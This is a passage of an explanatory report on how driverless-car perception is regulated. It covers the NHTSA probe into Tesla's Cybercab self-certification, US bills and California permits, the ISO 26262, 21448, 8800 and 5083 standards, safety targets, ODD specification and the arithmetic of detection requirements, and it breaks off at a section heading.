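On 3 September 2026, Tesla put a small number of Cybercabs into commercial service in Austin, Texas, and told NHTSA that it had certified them as meeting all applicable standards. The vehicles have no permanently attached steering wheel, pedals or mirrors. NHTSA opened an investigation the same day, covering an estimated 1,000 vehicles. In *Tesla self-certified the Cybercab. NHTSA is now investigating*, Stan (2026) contrasts Tesla's self-certification with the approach of Zoox, which had petitioned for an exemption and won approval weeks earlier.

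The dispute is over which federal standards are "applicable" to the Cybercab. Tesla's position is that federal rules on manual controls don't bind the vehicle, according to DaSilva (2026) in *Tesla Officially Launches Cybercab And Is Immediately Hit With NHTSA Safety Probe*. NHTSA is investigating, among other matters, how far Tesla relied on its own decision that certain standards didn't apply (*Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification*, 2026).

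Tesla's reading has some merit. Windscreen wipers are required so that a driver can see, and the requirement protects nobody if there is no driver. But NHTSA has proposed to exempt vehicles without manual controls from the standards on wipers and defrosting, which would be unnecessary if those standards already didn't apply to them. Tesla could reply that such amendments only clarify the law, and NHTSA says that its proposal on brakes would clarify some definitions. The existing standards remain in force until NHTSA finishes that work, as the agency stressed in Xinhua's *U.S. regulator opens probe into Tesla Cybercab self-certification* (2026).

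Zoox certified its own vehicle before Tesla did, in 2022, when NHTSA considered it "an outlier in the industry" for not seeking an exemption. The agency demanded Zoox's reasons that September and closed the investigation only after the company had applied for and received a demonstration exemption. That precedent suggests that such a dispute can last for years and end without a ruling on the legal question. Even a ruling against Tesla would probably provide little evidence about whether the Cybercab can perceive its surroundings, because the investigation concerns its certification against standards that don't test perception.

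### Why a perception standard is hard to write

On 10 March 2026 NHTSA announced that it was starting work on performance requirements for ADS, which it expects to issue as one or more new FMVSS. NHTSA's *Framework for Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) had already discussed how to apply the agency's standard-setting powers to these systems, and in January 2025 the agency proposed a voluntary programme that included independent assessment (NHTSA, 2025). According to Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026), the current effort responds to incidents in which robotaxis have driven around stopped school buses, entered construction zones and frozen at busy intersections.

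By law, an FMVSS must meet a need for safety, be practicable and use objective terms. A federal appeals court explained "objective" in 1972, when Chrysler challenged a standard on airbags. The court said that repeating a test under identical conditions must give identical results, and that the outcome must depend on instrument readings rather than anyone's opinion. It sent part of the standard back because NHTSA had not specified the crash-test dummy precisely enough. "Practicable" means that manufacturers can meet the requirement with available technology at a reasonable cost. In 1978 another court struck down parts of a standard for truck brakes, largely because the equipment needed to meet it wasn't reliable enough.

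Perception makes both tests difficult. A dummy has to resemble a person to a camera, a radar and a lidar at once, and the tester has to control the light, the background and the weather. Even then, the result may vary. If a car must avoid a dummy in five runs out of five and its software succeeds in 90 percent of runs, it will pass the test about 59 percent of the time (0.9 to the fifth power). Two laboratories that test identical cars will therefore disagree nearly half the time. A car that hits one pedestrian in ten should fail every time, but detecting that failure rate reliably would take many more runs.

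In 2024 NHTSA adopted a standard for automatic emergency braking that uses pedestrian dummies at specified positions and speeds and requires the car not to touch them. It could extend this approach to an automated driving system (ADS) by publishing a wide range of conditions, any of which it might test, so that manufacturers couldn't tune their software to a single case. But a manufacturer must be able to make sure in advance that its vehicles comply, and this becomes harder for a neural network as the range widens. NHTSA would have to choose between a narrow test that it can defend in court and a broad one that better measures how well the system drives.

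The Safety Act's objectivity requirement also makes it hard to copy the UN regulation, which the United States voted for in June, because that regulation relies on an auditor's judgement that a safety case is convincing. NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Cuts Red Tape to Safely Fast-Track Automated Vehicle Innovation* describes the agency's planned standards as the first in the world that can meet the Act's "strict objectivity requirements". NHTSA is also funding a three-year, $5 million consortium with an affiliate of SAE International to gather data for the standards. Morrison expects the first standards by the end of the Trump administration in January 2029, when the consortium, announced in July 2026, would still be at work.

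### The bills in Congress

Congress could avoid the problem by requiring a safety case by law. The BUILD America 250 Act, a $580 billion transport bill, would do this for commercial trucks and buses. It would give the Department of Transportation two years to write a standard requiring manufacturers to document that their vehicles are at least as safe as those with a human driver. The safety case would describe the sensors, software, backup equipment and ODD, and explain how the company had tested them. It would also have to show that the vehicle can, among other things, recognise the limits of its ODD, respond to pedestrians and cyclists, and reach a safe stop.

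The House transportation committee approved the bill by 62 votes to 2 on 22 May 2026. This was a committee vote, although the title of Peters, Fischer and Little's *House Passes Autonomous Vehicles Framework for Commercial Motor Vehicles* (2026) suggests a vote of the whole House. Some of the bill's provisions probably made agreement easier. A Level 3 truck would need a licensed person in the driver's seat, and any automated vehicle carrying hazardous materials or mainly children would need a human operator on board. Labour, industry and safety groups would have seats on a committee advising on further rules.

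The SELF DRIVE Act of 2026 would bring the safety case to passenger vehicles. As introduced, it would also raise the cap on exempted vehicles from 2,500 to 90,000 a year and limit what states may regulate. Developers and car makers want the higher cap and a single set of national rules. Safety groups object to putting so many exempted vehicles on the road before a performance standard exists, and state officials object to losing powers. Peters and colleagues reported in June that the House energy and commerce committee had not reached bipartisan agreement on the bill. Baker Donelson, writing after the Zoox decision, wrote that efforts in Congress "appear to have stalled". Any bill not enacted before this Congress ends in early January 2027 will lapse.

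### California's permits

States license drivers and regulate traffic, and some use those powers to decide who may run driverless cars. California's system is the most important because so many developers test there. Its Department of Motor Vehicles issues separate permits for testing with a safety driver, testing without one and deployment to the public. A robotaxi company also needs permission from the California Public Utilities Commission to carry passengers and charge fares. Even after Zoox received its federal exemption, Smart Cities Dive reported that the company was still working with regulators in California and Nevada on the requirements for paid rides.

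Under California's 2018 deployment rules, a company describes its ODD, summarises its testing and certifies that, based on the results, it considers the vehicles safe. The state doesn't run its own perception test. In that sense the permit is another form of self-certification, though one that California can withdraw quickly. In October 2023 a car run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, struck a pedestrian whom another vehicle had knocked into its path, then dragged her along the road while pulling over. The state suspended Cruise's driverless permits 22 days later, saying that the vehicles were unsafe and that the company had misrepresented information about them.

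### The case for and against self-certification

Manufacturers argue that self-certification lets them improve designs without waiting for an official to approve each change, and that rules written around human drivers block safer vehicles. MEMA (2026), the vehicle suppliers' association, supported the use of the exemption power for Zoox, arguing that it makes room for innovative designs, and called for technology-neutral regulation. The industry also complains that a company operating in many states faces many sets of rules, and NHTSA makes the same argument in promising to end the "patchwork".

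Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, an alliance of consumer groups and insurers, has long called for a federal "vision test", like the eye test for a driving licence, that a driverless car would have to pass before sale. State administrators have a more practical concern, because they and local police have to deal with cars that block fire engines. In July 2026 Morrison told developers to fix "a clear pattern" of driverless vehicles interfering with first responders, which suggests that the states' concern is justified.

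Self-certification works for brakes because NHTSA can buy a car, repeat the test and catch a false declaration. NHTSA has no test to repeat for perception, so the threat of being caught is a much weaker deterrent. A vision test would help, but it would have all the difficulties of an objective standard, and a car could pass it and still fail to detect a child between two parked vans.

Reporting conditions like Zoox's look more useful in the short run, and Baker Donelson notes that NHTSA wants the data partly to help it write a national standard. But NHTSA can impose them only because Zoox needed an exemption. The agency is rewriting its standards on brakes, wipers and other equipment so that vehicles without manual controls can comply, and says individual exemptions may then no longer be necessary. If it finishes before it has a performance standard for the ADS, companies like Zoox will be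 able to certify their own vehicles, and NHTSA will lose its power to attach such conditions to new vehicles.

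## What the automotive safety standards cover and what they miss

Neither the UN rules nor the American ones explain how to engineer a safe perception system. Manufacturers learn much of this from technical standards, chiefly four documents from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). The main two are ISO 26262, which covers faults, and ISO 21448, which covers functions that work as designed but aren't good enough. ISO/PAS 8800 adds guidance on AI, and ISO/TS 5083 covers the automated driving system as a whole. Each requires different work on the same hazard, such as a vehicle that fails to brake for a pedestrian.

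### Rating the hazard under ISO 26262

ISO 26262 starts with a hazard analysis and risk assessment. Engineers describe what the vehicle might do wrong in a particular situation and rate that event on three scales. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues at Qualcomm, 2026) describes these scales. Severity runs from S0 (no injuries) to S3 (injuries the victim may not survive). Exposure measures how likely the situation is, from E1 (very low) to E4 (high). Controllability runs from C0 (people can generally control the event) to C3 (difficult or impossible to control).

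A table in the standard converts the three ratings into an automotive safety integrity level (ASIL), which determines how rigorous the development has to be. If no rating is zero, the level depends only on their sum. A sum of 10 gives ASIL D, 9 gives C, 8 gives B and 7 gives A. Anything lower gives QM, for "quality management", which means normal quality control is enough.

For a robotaxi that drives through a city at 45 mph, hitting a pedestrian is rated S3 for severity. Exposure is E4 because people cross in front of the car every day, and controllability is C3 because nobody on board can brake. These numbers add up to 10, so the hazard gets ASIL D. For a Level 3 system that works only on motorways, where pedestrians are rare, an engineer might choose E2, which gives ASIL B. An assessor should then check that the system can't operate anywhere else.

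Shinde, Hajieghrary and colleagues (2026), several of whom work for the self-driving truck company Torc Robotics, argue in *Re-imagining ISO 26262 in the Age of Autonomous Vehicles* that the standard's controllability rating assumes an attentive driver and can't apply directly at Levels 4 and 5. Engineers can avoid the problem by always choosing C3, the rating for the least controllable hazards. This is cautious, but it gives a vehicle with an excellent fallback the same rating as one with none.

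Shinde and colleagues would supplement controllability with "transferability", the vehicle's ability to switch to its fallback and reach a stable state in time. Engineers would grade it from T0 to T3 for a given type of fault in a given part of the ODD, using a cautious estimate of the success rate in tests, and compare the result with the grade the designers had claimed. For example, a truck designed to pull onto the shoulder might only manage to stop in its lane when the shoulder is blocked. Transferability would be useful for faults that the vehicle detects, but would do little when the perception software misses a pedestrian, because the vehicle would have no reason to start its fallback.

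### How the standard handles a failed camera chip

The engineers next turn the hazard into a safety goal, such as "the vehicle shall brake for pedestrians in its path". They break the goal down into requirements for the system and then for its hardware and software. Each requirement inherits the goal's ASIL.

*AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles*, a 2025 paper by Skoglund, Warg and colleagues at the Swedish research institute RISE, summarises the typical sensor failures listed in ISO 26262. A signal can go out of range, be off by a constant amount, oscillate, or get stuck at a value that looks valid. A camera chip that freezes and keeps sending the same picture of an empty road has failed in this last way, and the failure is hard to catch because nothing is wrong with the picture itself.

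The standard's remedies include comparing redundant inputs, checking one sensor against another and rejecting implausible readings. For instance, if the wheels are turning at 45 mph and the camera image hasn't changed, the camera has failed. Engineers can test this check by fault injection, deliberately freezing the image and timing the response. The vehicle has to respond before the fault can lead to harm, and at 45 mph it travels 10 metres in half a second.

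Similar checks operate inside the chips. *RISC-V Functional Safety for Autonomous Automotive Systems* (Andreasyan, Struve and colleagues, 2026) describes a processor certified to ASIL D that uses lockstep, in which two cores run the same instructions and a circuit compares their results. Its memory has error-correcting codes. The ISO 26262 target at ASIL D is less than one random hardware failure that violates the safety goal per 100 million hours of operation.

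Andreasyan and colleagues also mention ASIL B perception running alongside ASIL D braking, which looks odd if a missed pedestrian is an ASIL D hazard. This may be because ISO 26262 allows a designer to split an ASIL D requirement between two ASIL B elements if they are sufficiently independent. A camera and a lidar with separate power supplies might qualify, but an assessor should also ask whether their software was trained on the same data, because two networks with the same gap in their training could miss the same pedestrian.

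### Where the method stalls on a trained network

A neural network can fail to recognise a pedestrian even when every chip works. Part 6 of ISO 26262 covers software, and Salay and Czarnecki (2018) of the University of Waterloo went through its requirements one by one in *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software*. They found that it rests on the principle that if developers work rigorously enough, the remaining risk from software errors will be acceptable. Part 6 lists 83 methods, from coding rules to types of test, and recommends more of them as the ASIL rises.

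These methods assume a complete specification of what the software should do. Salay and Czarnecki show how hard this is to write for a pedestrian detector. An upright object with a head, a torso, two arms and two legs is almost certainly a pedestrian, but that description leaves out a person in a wheelchair. A rule that pedestrians are less than 8 feet tall covers all of them, but most dustbins also fit it. Adding more rules doesn't solve the problem, because "leg" and "torso" are as hard to define in terms of pixels as "pedestrian". Developers therefore train the network on examples, but no set of examples covers every pedestrian the software will have to detect.

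Code coverage is a poor measure of how thoroughly a neural network has been tested. Part 6 requires developers to measure how much of the program their tests have exercised, by counting the statements executed, the branches taken and the conditions that affected a decision. In a handwritten program, this reveals untested code. But a neural network performs much the same multiplications and additions on every image, and what it has learned is in its weights. One photograph of an empty road can therefore run nearly every line of code without showing how the network handles pedestrians. Researchers have proposed instead counting the artificial neurons that the tests activate, but a high count doesn't show that the tests included the kinds of pedestrians the network needs to recognize.

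Salay and Czarnecki estimated how much of Part 6 remains usable for a trained model, giving more weight to the methods it recommends more strongly. Without a specification, about half of the verification methods (for checking the design and code) and half of the testing methods remain usable. If there is a specification but nobody can interpret the software, nearly all the testing methods remain usable but only about a quarter of the verification methods do. A pedestrian detector has both problems. In an earlier paper, *An Analysis of ISO 26262*, Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki (2017) found that about 40 percent of the techniques for individual software units don't apply to a trained model at all. One example is the rule against using a variable name twice.

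Part 6 is also stricter than the hardware rules. ISO 26262 accepts a small rate of hardware failure because every chip eventually fails, but it expects developers to fix any software error they find. Werling, Faller and colleagues (2025), who describe the methods behind BMW's first Level 3 system in *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving*, consider this the standard's most serious limitation for an ADS. Their example is a requirement to detect a pedestrian within 50 metres and locate her to within 1 metre, which no current perception system can meet every time, however much its developers improve it. Salay and Czarnecki used the 2011 edition of ISO 26262 and Werling and colleagues used the 2018 edition, so the problem remained after a revision.

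One partial remedy, proposed by Salay and Czarnecki, is to allow machine learning only where developers can't write an adequate specification. "Detect obstacles within 10 metres" is specific enough for conventional software using lidar or radar, and it covers pedestrians too. A rule of this kind might have helped in Tempe, where the car detected the pedestrian but misclassified her. However, a car that brakes for every obstacle will also brake for plastic bags.

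Where a network is unavoidable, they would require developers to specify as much of its behaviour as they can and to write separate requirements for the data. One requirement could be that adding snow to a picture never changes whether the network finds a pedestrian in it. Developers would also have to investigate why the network passed a test, in case it had recognised the crosswalk instead of the person.

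None of this helps much with end-to-end systems, the subject of Japan's paper at the UN. ISO 26262 assumes that a system consists of stable components that an assessor can examine separately. Salay and colleagues pointed out that retraining can arbitrarily change a model's internal structure, and they recommended that the standard not encourage end-to-end systems.

### Hazards without a fault: ISO 21448

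ISO 26262 rests on the assumption that a vehicle is safe if it does what its designers intended. Werling and colleagues illustrate the gap this leaves with a car that hits a pothole at full speed. If nobody has written a requirement to slow down for potholes, the car has not malfunctioned, so the analysis does not cover the hazard. The Tempe crash fits this pattern because Uber's software performed as designed when it failed to classify Herzberg as a pedestrian.

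ISO 21448, which deals with such cases, distinguishes an insufficiency of specification, such as the missing jaywalker, from a performance insufficiency, such as a camera's limited range (ISO, 2022). Either can stay hidden until a triggering condition exposes it. In the standard's example, an emergency braking system mistakes a road sign for a vehicle and brakes on the highway. The insufficiency is the software's tendency to misclassify, and the triggering condition is whatever made this sign look like a vehicle. For a missed pedestrian, the triggering condition might be low sun behind someone in a pale coat.

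The developer has to search systematically for these conditions, covering the sensors, the planner and foreseeable misuse. If the vehicle's response to one of them isn't acceptable, the developer can improve the system, restrict its use or hand control to a person. For example, a car that can't detect pale coats against low sun could be given a better camera or made to drive more slowly when the sun is low. The developer then tests the sensors, the planner and the whole vehicle, decides whether to recommend release, and keeps watching for new problems once customers are using the vehicle.

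ISO 21448 groups scenarios by whether the developer knows about them and whether the vehicle behaves hazardously in them. A pedestrian on a crosswalk at noon should be known and safe. Before Uber's crash, a person pushing a bicycle across the middle of the block was an unknown and hazardous scenario for the company. Long test drives and simulation turn some unknown scenarios into known ones, and design changes then make the hazardous ones safe. Some unknown hazardous scenarios will always remain. Since nobody can list them, the developer has to estimate their risk, for example from how often test drives still encounter unexpected scenarios.

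An ASIL on a camera module indicates how rigorously its supplier guarded against faults, so a buyer needs other evidence of how well the module detects pedestrians. Abbaspour and colleagues analysed a Level 2 feature in which perception decides whether the road is suitable for hands-off driving. Under ISO 26262, unwanted activation of the feature rated only QM because the driver remained responsible. Under ISO 21448, the same event still needed further analysis because it could cause severe injuries and a driver might not always prevent them.

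### The criteria that ISO 21448 leaves to the developer

Under ISO 21448, the developer decides how safe the vehicle has to be. The developer sets an acceptance criterion, which expresses a reasonable level of risk, and validation targets, which are the test results that would show that the vehicle meets the criterion. The standard's example of a criterion is "one accident per X km", and its example of a target is an endurance run of Y hours without hazardous behaviour, but it gives no values for X or Y.

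Abbaspour and colleagues list four principles that developers use to fill them in. One requires the new system to be at least as good overall as what it replaces, and another, positive risk balance, requires its benefits to outweigh any new risks. A third requires the developer to reduce risk as far as reasonably practicable. The last, minimum endogenous mortality, compares the added risk with the natural death rate of the healthiest age group.

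These principles can lead to different conclusions. If a vehicle saved many of its own passengers but hit slightly more pedestrians than human drivers do, it could have a positive risk balance. The "reasonably practicable" principle would still require the developer to fix the pedestrian problem if a better camera would do it at modest cost. ISO 21448 permits either principle, so an assessor needs to know which one the developer chose and why.

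Even with a criterion in place, someone has to work out what it means for each sensor. Werling and colleagues complain that ISO 21448 recommends breaking the vehicle's target down in this way but is vague about how to do it. They give a simplified example of their own method, in which a car brakes if at least two of its three sensors (camera, lidar and radar) detect a pedestrian. In 1,000 test encounters, the camera misses no pedestrians, the lidar misses one and the radar misses two. Werling and colleagues estimate each sensor's failure probability by adding one to its number of misses and dividing by 1,002, so that a sensor with no misses doesn't count as perfect.

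If the sensors fail independently, at least two of them will miss the same pedestrian about 1.1 times in 100,000 encounters. To support the same figure by testing only the complete car, BMW's engineers would need about 100,000 encounters without a failure. Analysing the sensors separately therefore reduces the testing by a factor of 100.

Most of that saving depends on sensors failing independently, which the paper explicitly assumes for a first analysis. If one encounter in 10,000 involved something like heavy spray that blinds two sensors at once, the true failure rate would be about ten times the estimate, and 1,000 test encounters would probably not include one such case. The paper's wider framework, which has a step for analysing dependent performance, supported the approval of BMW's system. But that system drives only in motorway traffic jams at up to 60 km/h, where far fewer conditions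 can arise than in a city.

### Do the standards ignore neural networks?

Researchers sometimes claim that the two main standards, ISO 26262 and ISO 21448, don't deal with neural networks. *Towards a Systematic Risk Assessment of Deep Neural Network Limitations* (Pavlitska, Gerking and Zöllner, 2026) states that neither explicitly mentions deep neural networks, the many-layered kind that most perception software uses.

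This is misleading for ISO 21448. ISO notes in the introduction that failures to perceive the environment correctly and a lack of robustness to changes in sensor input are particularly relevant to algorithms that use machine learning. A table of hazards puts the insufficiencies of AI-based algorithms within the standard's scope, and the bibliography includes a paper on deep learning for computer vision. Simkin (2023) reports in *AI and Functional Safety* that the standard also has an annex section called "Implications for Machine Learning". Its 2019 forerunner (ISO, 2019) already had annexes on testing perception systems and on off-line training. Pavlitska and colleagues themselves include a table that credits ISO 21448 with covering several weaknesses of neural networks.

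The criticism has some basis. The annexes to ISO 21448 are informative, meaning they offer guidance but contain no requirements. A developer can comply with the standard without following their advice on machine learning, but must still analyse the hazards that a neural network creates.

The claim is closer to the truth for ISO 26262. Its rules do apply to the computer that runs a pedestrian detector's network and to the ordinary software around it. But its software methods are for programs that people write, and Salay and Czarnecki's analysis shows that many of them have no sensible equivalent for a trained model.

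### ISO/PAS 8800 and the life of an AI model

ISO published ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence*, in December 2024 to fill this gap. The document covers the whole life of an AI system, from its safety requirements and data to its design, testing and deployment. A PAS, or publicly available specification, needs less agreement among experts than a full international standard, so ISO can publish it sooner.

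ISO/PAS 8800 works alongside the older standards. Skoglund and colleagues explain that it covers the trained model, while ISO 26262 still covers the non-AI parts. In a pedestrian detector, the network would therefore come under ISO/PAS 8800, while the camera and the conventional code that resizes the pictures would stay under ISO 26262. ISO 21448 also applies because the function depends on complex sensors. ISO/PAS 8800 adapts the methods of both older standards to AI, as Salako and Muhammad (2026) note in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*.

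The AI life cycle begins when the vehicle's engineers assign a safety requirement to the AI system, such as detecting pedestrians at 50 metres in rain without exceeding a stated miss rate. The AI developers work out what data they need, then train the model and test it against the requirement. If it fails, they look for the cause in the requirement, the data or the model. They test the model again after installing it in the vehicle.

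Sometimes the model can't meet its requirement, perhaps because there is too little suitable data or because it does badly in conditions unlike those it was trained on. Under ISO/PAS 8800, the problem then goes back to the vehicle's engineers, who can, for example, add a different type of sensor or exclude heavy rain from the ODD. This is more realistic than expecting the software team to fix every error.

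The data need their own requirements. According to Skoglund and colleagues, the data have to be relevant, sufficiently representative, and as complete and free of errors as possible. If the ODD includes school streets at dusk, the developer needs accurately labeled pictures of children at dusk. The data can also go out of date, for instance when a new kind of scooter becomes popular, so the developer has to keep checking after deployment that the original assumptions still hold.

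All this work supports an assurance argument, an explanation of why the evidence shows that the AI is safe enough. *Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design* (2025) describes it as an activity that spans the whole life cycle. This is sensible because a team that starts by claiming "the model detects children at dusk" will find out early if it has no pictures of children at dusk. If the team writes the argument at the end, it may not discover the gap until the assessment.

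A common way to reduce the safety requirements on an AI component is to add a simpler monitor that can override it. Skoglund and colleagues apply this to a model that estimates how much charge is left in a car battery. The monitor measures voltage and temperature and blocks the model's output before the battery can overheat. They warn that unless the monitor catches every dangerous failure, the model must still meet some of the safety requirements. Pedestrian detection has no equally simple measurement to rely on. A lidar that checks for any solid object ahead probably comes closest, but fog can impair both the lidar and the camera.

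ISO/PAS 8800 has two important gaps. Werling and colleagues note that it assumes someone has already turned the vehicle's overall safety target into error rates for the AI. ISO 21448 leaves this step to the developer with little guidance, so neither document explains how to do it. ISO/PAS 8800 also concentrates on machine learning in general. Its scope statement, reproduced in BSI's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence*, excludes the details of specific methods, such as deep neural networks. The developer still has to choose the tests and pass marks for a pedestrian detector.

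### ISO/TS 5083 and the whole system

A good pedestrian detector doesn't prevent a crash if the planner doesn't use its output. ISO/TS 5083, *Road vehicles — Safety for automated driving systems* (April 2025), is a technical specification that covers the complete ADS at Levels 3 and 4. It starts from top-level safety objectives and gives guidance on design, testing and the period after deployment. For the pedestrian hazard, the developer would have to show that perception, planner, brakes and fallback together prevent the collision. A draft that Simkin described in 2023 also had an annex on AI safety and cybersecurity.

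The specification doesn't cover Level 5. According to ISO, it also exempts any ADS that was already in operation or under development when the specification was published. Because development takes years, many vehicles that authorities assess in the near future could be exempt. An assessor can still use the specification as a checklist for these vehicles.

| Standard | Hazard covered | Demand on perception | Main gap |
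|---|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262:2018 | A fault in hardware or software, such as a frozen camera | Detect the fault and respond in time; develop the software as rigorously as its ASIL requires | Assumes a complete specification and code that people can read |
| ISO 21448:2022 | A working system that misses the pedestrian | Find triggering conditions, test known scenarios and search for unknown ones | Leaves the acceptance criteria, and how to divide them among the sensors, to the developer |
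| ISO/PAS 8800:2024 | Wrong output from an AI model | Set requirements for the model and its data; test both and argue that the result is safe | Assumes that the model already has a target; no details on deep neural networks |
| ISO/TS 5083:2025 | Unsafe behaviour of the whole ADS at Levels 3 and 4 | Show that perception is good enough for the rest of the system | Exempts systems already in development; excludes Level 5 |

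### Legal status and revisions

None of the four documents is legally binding in itself. ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 come closest, because regulators refer to them. UN Regulation No. 157, on Level 3 lane keeping, requires those who assess a manufacturer's safety documents to be competent in ISO 26262 and in the 2019 forerunner of ISO 21448. It doesn't oblige the manufacturer to follow either, but a manufacturer that ignores them will have a lot to justify to these assessors. BSI's *BS ISO 21448:2022* (2022) goes further and describes ISO 21448 as a potential means of complying with UN type-approval rules.

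ISO/PAS 8800 and ISO/TS 5083 are voluntary guidance, as are two American standards that developers often use with them, UL 4600 on safety cases and IEEE 2846 on the assumptions about other road users that a planner uses. A contract can still make any of these binding, and car makers routinely require their suppliers to follow ISO 26262.

ISO is revising all four of its documents. It marked ISO 21448 for revision in October 2025, ISO/TS 5083 in December 2025 and ISO/PAS 8800 in February 2026. A manufacturer should therefore agree with its suppliers and assessors on which edition of each document applies to a project.

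The third edition of ISO 26262 is further along. ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 1*, on vocabulary, was still a working draft in March 2026. The draft of ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 8*, on supporting processes, went to ballot on 14 October 2026, with voting open until early January 2027. UL's *What to Expect with Version 3 of ISO 26262* (2024) gave 2027 as the earliest publication date and listed AI among the topics to update. But the draft of Part 8 still excludes the "nominal performance" of electronic systems, so ISO 21448 will probably still have to cover how well a working camera detects pedestrians.

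## Turning a safety target into requirements for perception

ISO 21448 leaves the developer to decide how safe a vehicle has to be and what that means for its sensors. Testers need a measurable requirement, such as "report a pedestrian in the car's path from at least 23 metres away, and dangerously miss no more than one in 100 million", because they can't test a pedestrian detector against the phrase "free of unreasonable risk". To write such a requirement, the developer needs a safety goal, a precise description of the ODD and some arithmetic whose assumptions hold on the road.

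### Choosing the goal

The main candidates are absence of unreasonable risk, fewer casualties than human drivers cause, and the performance of a competent and careful driver.

The ISO standards apply "absence of unreasonable risk" to each hazard, so a developer can't use a good overall record to excuse a detector that misses wheelchair users. The EU's definition offers less of this protection because it concerns overall risk. The drawback of the ISO phrase is that it sets no numerical limit.

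Human casualty rates provide a numerical safety target, and the comparison has an obvious moral appeal. Germany's ethics commission on automated driving wrote in 2017 that licensing was unjustifiable without "at least a diminution in harm compared with human driving". *MTBF Model for AVs* (Oboril, Buerkle and colleagues, 2022) calculates how safely humans drive on German motorways. In 2019 there were 19,980 accidents with severe or fatal injuries over 252.8 billion kilometres, or about one every 130,000 hours at an average of 100 km/h. The researchers, who work for Intel and Mobileye, suggest that an automated vehicle should be 10 to 100 times better than a human, with one collision in 1 million or 10 million hours. But an average doesn't show who gets hurt, and motorway figures don't cover pedestrians, who aren't allowed there, so a robotaxi developer would need urban data.

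Matching a competent and careful driver is the easiest goal to apply to a single situation. If such a driver would have stopped for a child, the car should too, and we can judge this without years of crash statistics. The goal also avoids giving the ADS credit for driving better than drunk drivers. Under draft UNECE guidance, manufacturers should account for national differences when they apply it. However, the goal doesn't settle how often the system may fail, since even careful drivers occasionally overlook someone.

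The goals work best together. Casualty figures give a rate, and the careful driver gives a standard for timing, such as how soon the car should brake after a child comes into view. Absence of unreasonable risk is a check on individual hazards. A manufacturer that relied on casualty figures alone would not meet the UN rules, which require both of the other goals.

### Writing an ODD that someone can test

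The speeds, road surfaces and numbers of pedestrians in the arithmetic come from the ODD. ISO 34503, *Road Vehicles* (2023), specifies how to write an ODD for Levels 3 and 4. It draws on PAS 1883, which BSI, Britain's national standards body, first published as *Operational Design Domain (ODD) taxonomy for an automated driving system (ADS)* (2020). The current edition, *Operational design domain* (2025), is a guide to applying ISO 34503.

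The taxonomy has three branches, each divided into finer categories. Scenery covers things that don't move, such as roads, junctions and school zones. Environmental conditions include weather and light. Dynamic elements are the traffic and the vehicle itself. Under the 2020 specification, a developer who lists a broad category accepts everything below it, so listing "junctions" includes roundabouts even if the developer has never tested one.

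ISO's draft standard *Road Vehicles* (2022) has rules for stating what the ODD includes, excludes and allows only under a condition. BSI gives the example of a vehicle that may drive at 70 mph in dry weather but only 40 mph in rain. The draft also calls for objective boundaries, meaning two people with the same instruments should agree on whether the car is inside its ODD. The entries below are illustrative.

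| Vague entry | Testable entry |
|---|---|
| City streets | Roads inside a mapped area with a limit of 50 km/h or less; motorways excluded |
| Light rain | Rainfall up to 5 mm/h, averaged over five minutes |
| Lit streets at night | At least 10 lux at the road surface |
| Slower in the wet | No more than 40 km/h when rainfall exceeds 2 mm/h |

With these entries, a tester can run the car in rain of 5 mm/h, where it should drive normally, and 6 mm/h, where it should recognise that it has left its ODD. The averaging period matters because a five-minute cloudburst barely changes an hourly average. BSI's *PAS 1883 Operational design domain*, the scope statement for the new guide, says the guide will include detailed examples of how to describe rainfall in space and time.

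ISO 34503 does not cover test procedures for these conditions or how the car should monitor them. BSI's 2020 specification required developers to demonstrate test procedures for the conditions in their ODD, and an assessor could reasonably still ask for those procedures.

### How far the car has to see

If a car is to stop before it reaches a stationary pedestrian, it has to detect her from at least this distance:

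range = vt + v²/2a

Here v is the speed, t is the delay before the brakes take effect and a is the deceleration. With an illustrative delay of 0.5 seconds and braking at 6 metres per second squared, a car at 50 km/h travels 7 metres during the delay and 16 while braking, so it needs a range of about 23 metres. At 130 km/h the distances are 18 and 109 metres, for a total of about 127. On a slippery road that allows only 3 metres per second squared, the total at 130 km/h rises to about 235 metres.

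A developer whose detector reaches only 127 metres therefore has to keep the car below about 94 km/h on that slippery road. That speed limit then becomes a condition of the ODD.

These are minimums, because they let the bumper stop at the pedestrian. The delay also has to include the time perception takes to confirm what it has detected. If the software waits for ten images at ten images per second, that takes a full second, which adds 36 metres at 130 km/h. Longer range doesn't help when a child is hidden behind a van, so the planner has to slow the vehicle in advance.

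*Towards a Framework to Manage Perceptual Uncertainty for Safe Automated Driving* (Czarnecki and Salay, 2019) recommends that a perception specification give a detection range for each scenario, along with limits on uncertainty and timing. The specification should also describe whatever makes pedestrians harder to detect, such as poor light, unusual clothing or a parked car that hides their legs. *The missing link* (Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues, 2021) cites a requirement to locate pedestrians to within 50 centimetres, which other researchers had derived from the rule that a car must stop at an occupied crossing. *Formalizing and Evaluating Requirements of Perception Systems for Automated Vehicles* (2022) proposes writing such requirements in a formal logic, so that software can check them and companies can exchange them without ambiguity.

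### How often it may miss someone

As an illustration, suppose the developer allows one dangerous miss of a pedestrian per 10 million hours, which matches the stricter of the two targets from Oboril and colleagues. Suppose the car also has ten encounters an hour with pedestrians for whom it must brake or steer. It would have 100 million of these encounters in 10 million hours, so perception may dangerously miss the pedestrian in at most one such encounter in 100 million.

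That figure is very demanding. *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections and their Effect on Safety* (2025) assumes that perception has a one-in-10,000 chance of failing in each hazardous state, and calls this quite small given the measured reliability of real systems. If that rate applied to every encounter, the car would dangerously miss a pedestrian about once every 1,000 hours.

The calculation also allocates the whole budget to missed pedestrians. If the target of 10 million hours must also cover missed vehicles, planning errors and failed brakes, only a fraction of the budget is left for the pedestrian detector.

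### Why a per-frame error rate doesn't give the answer

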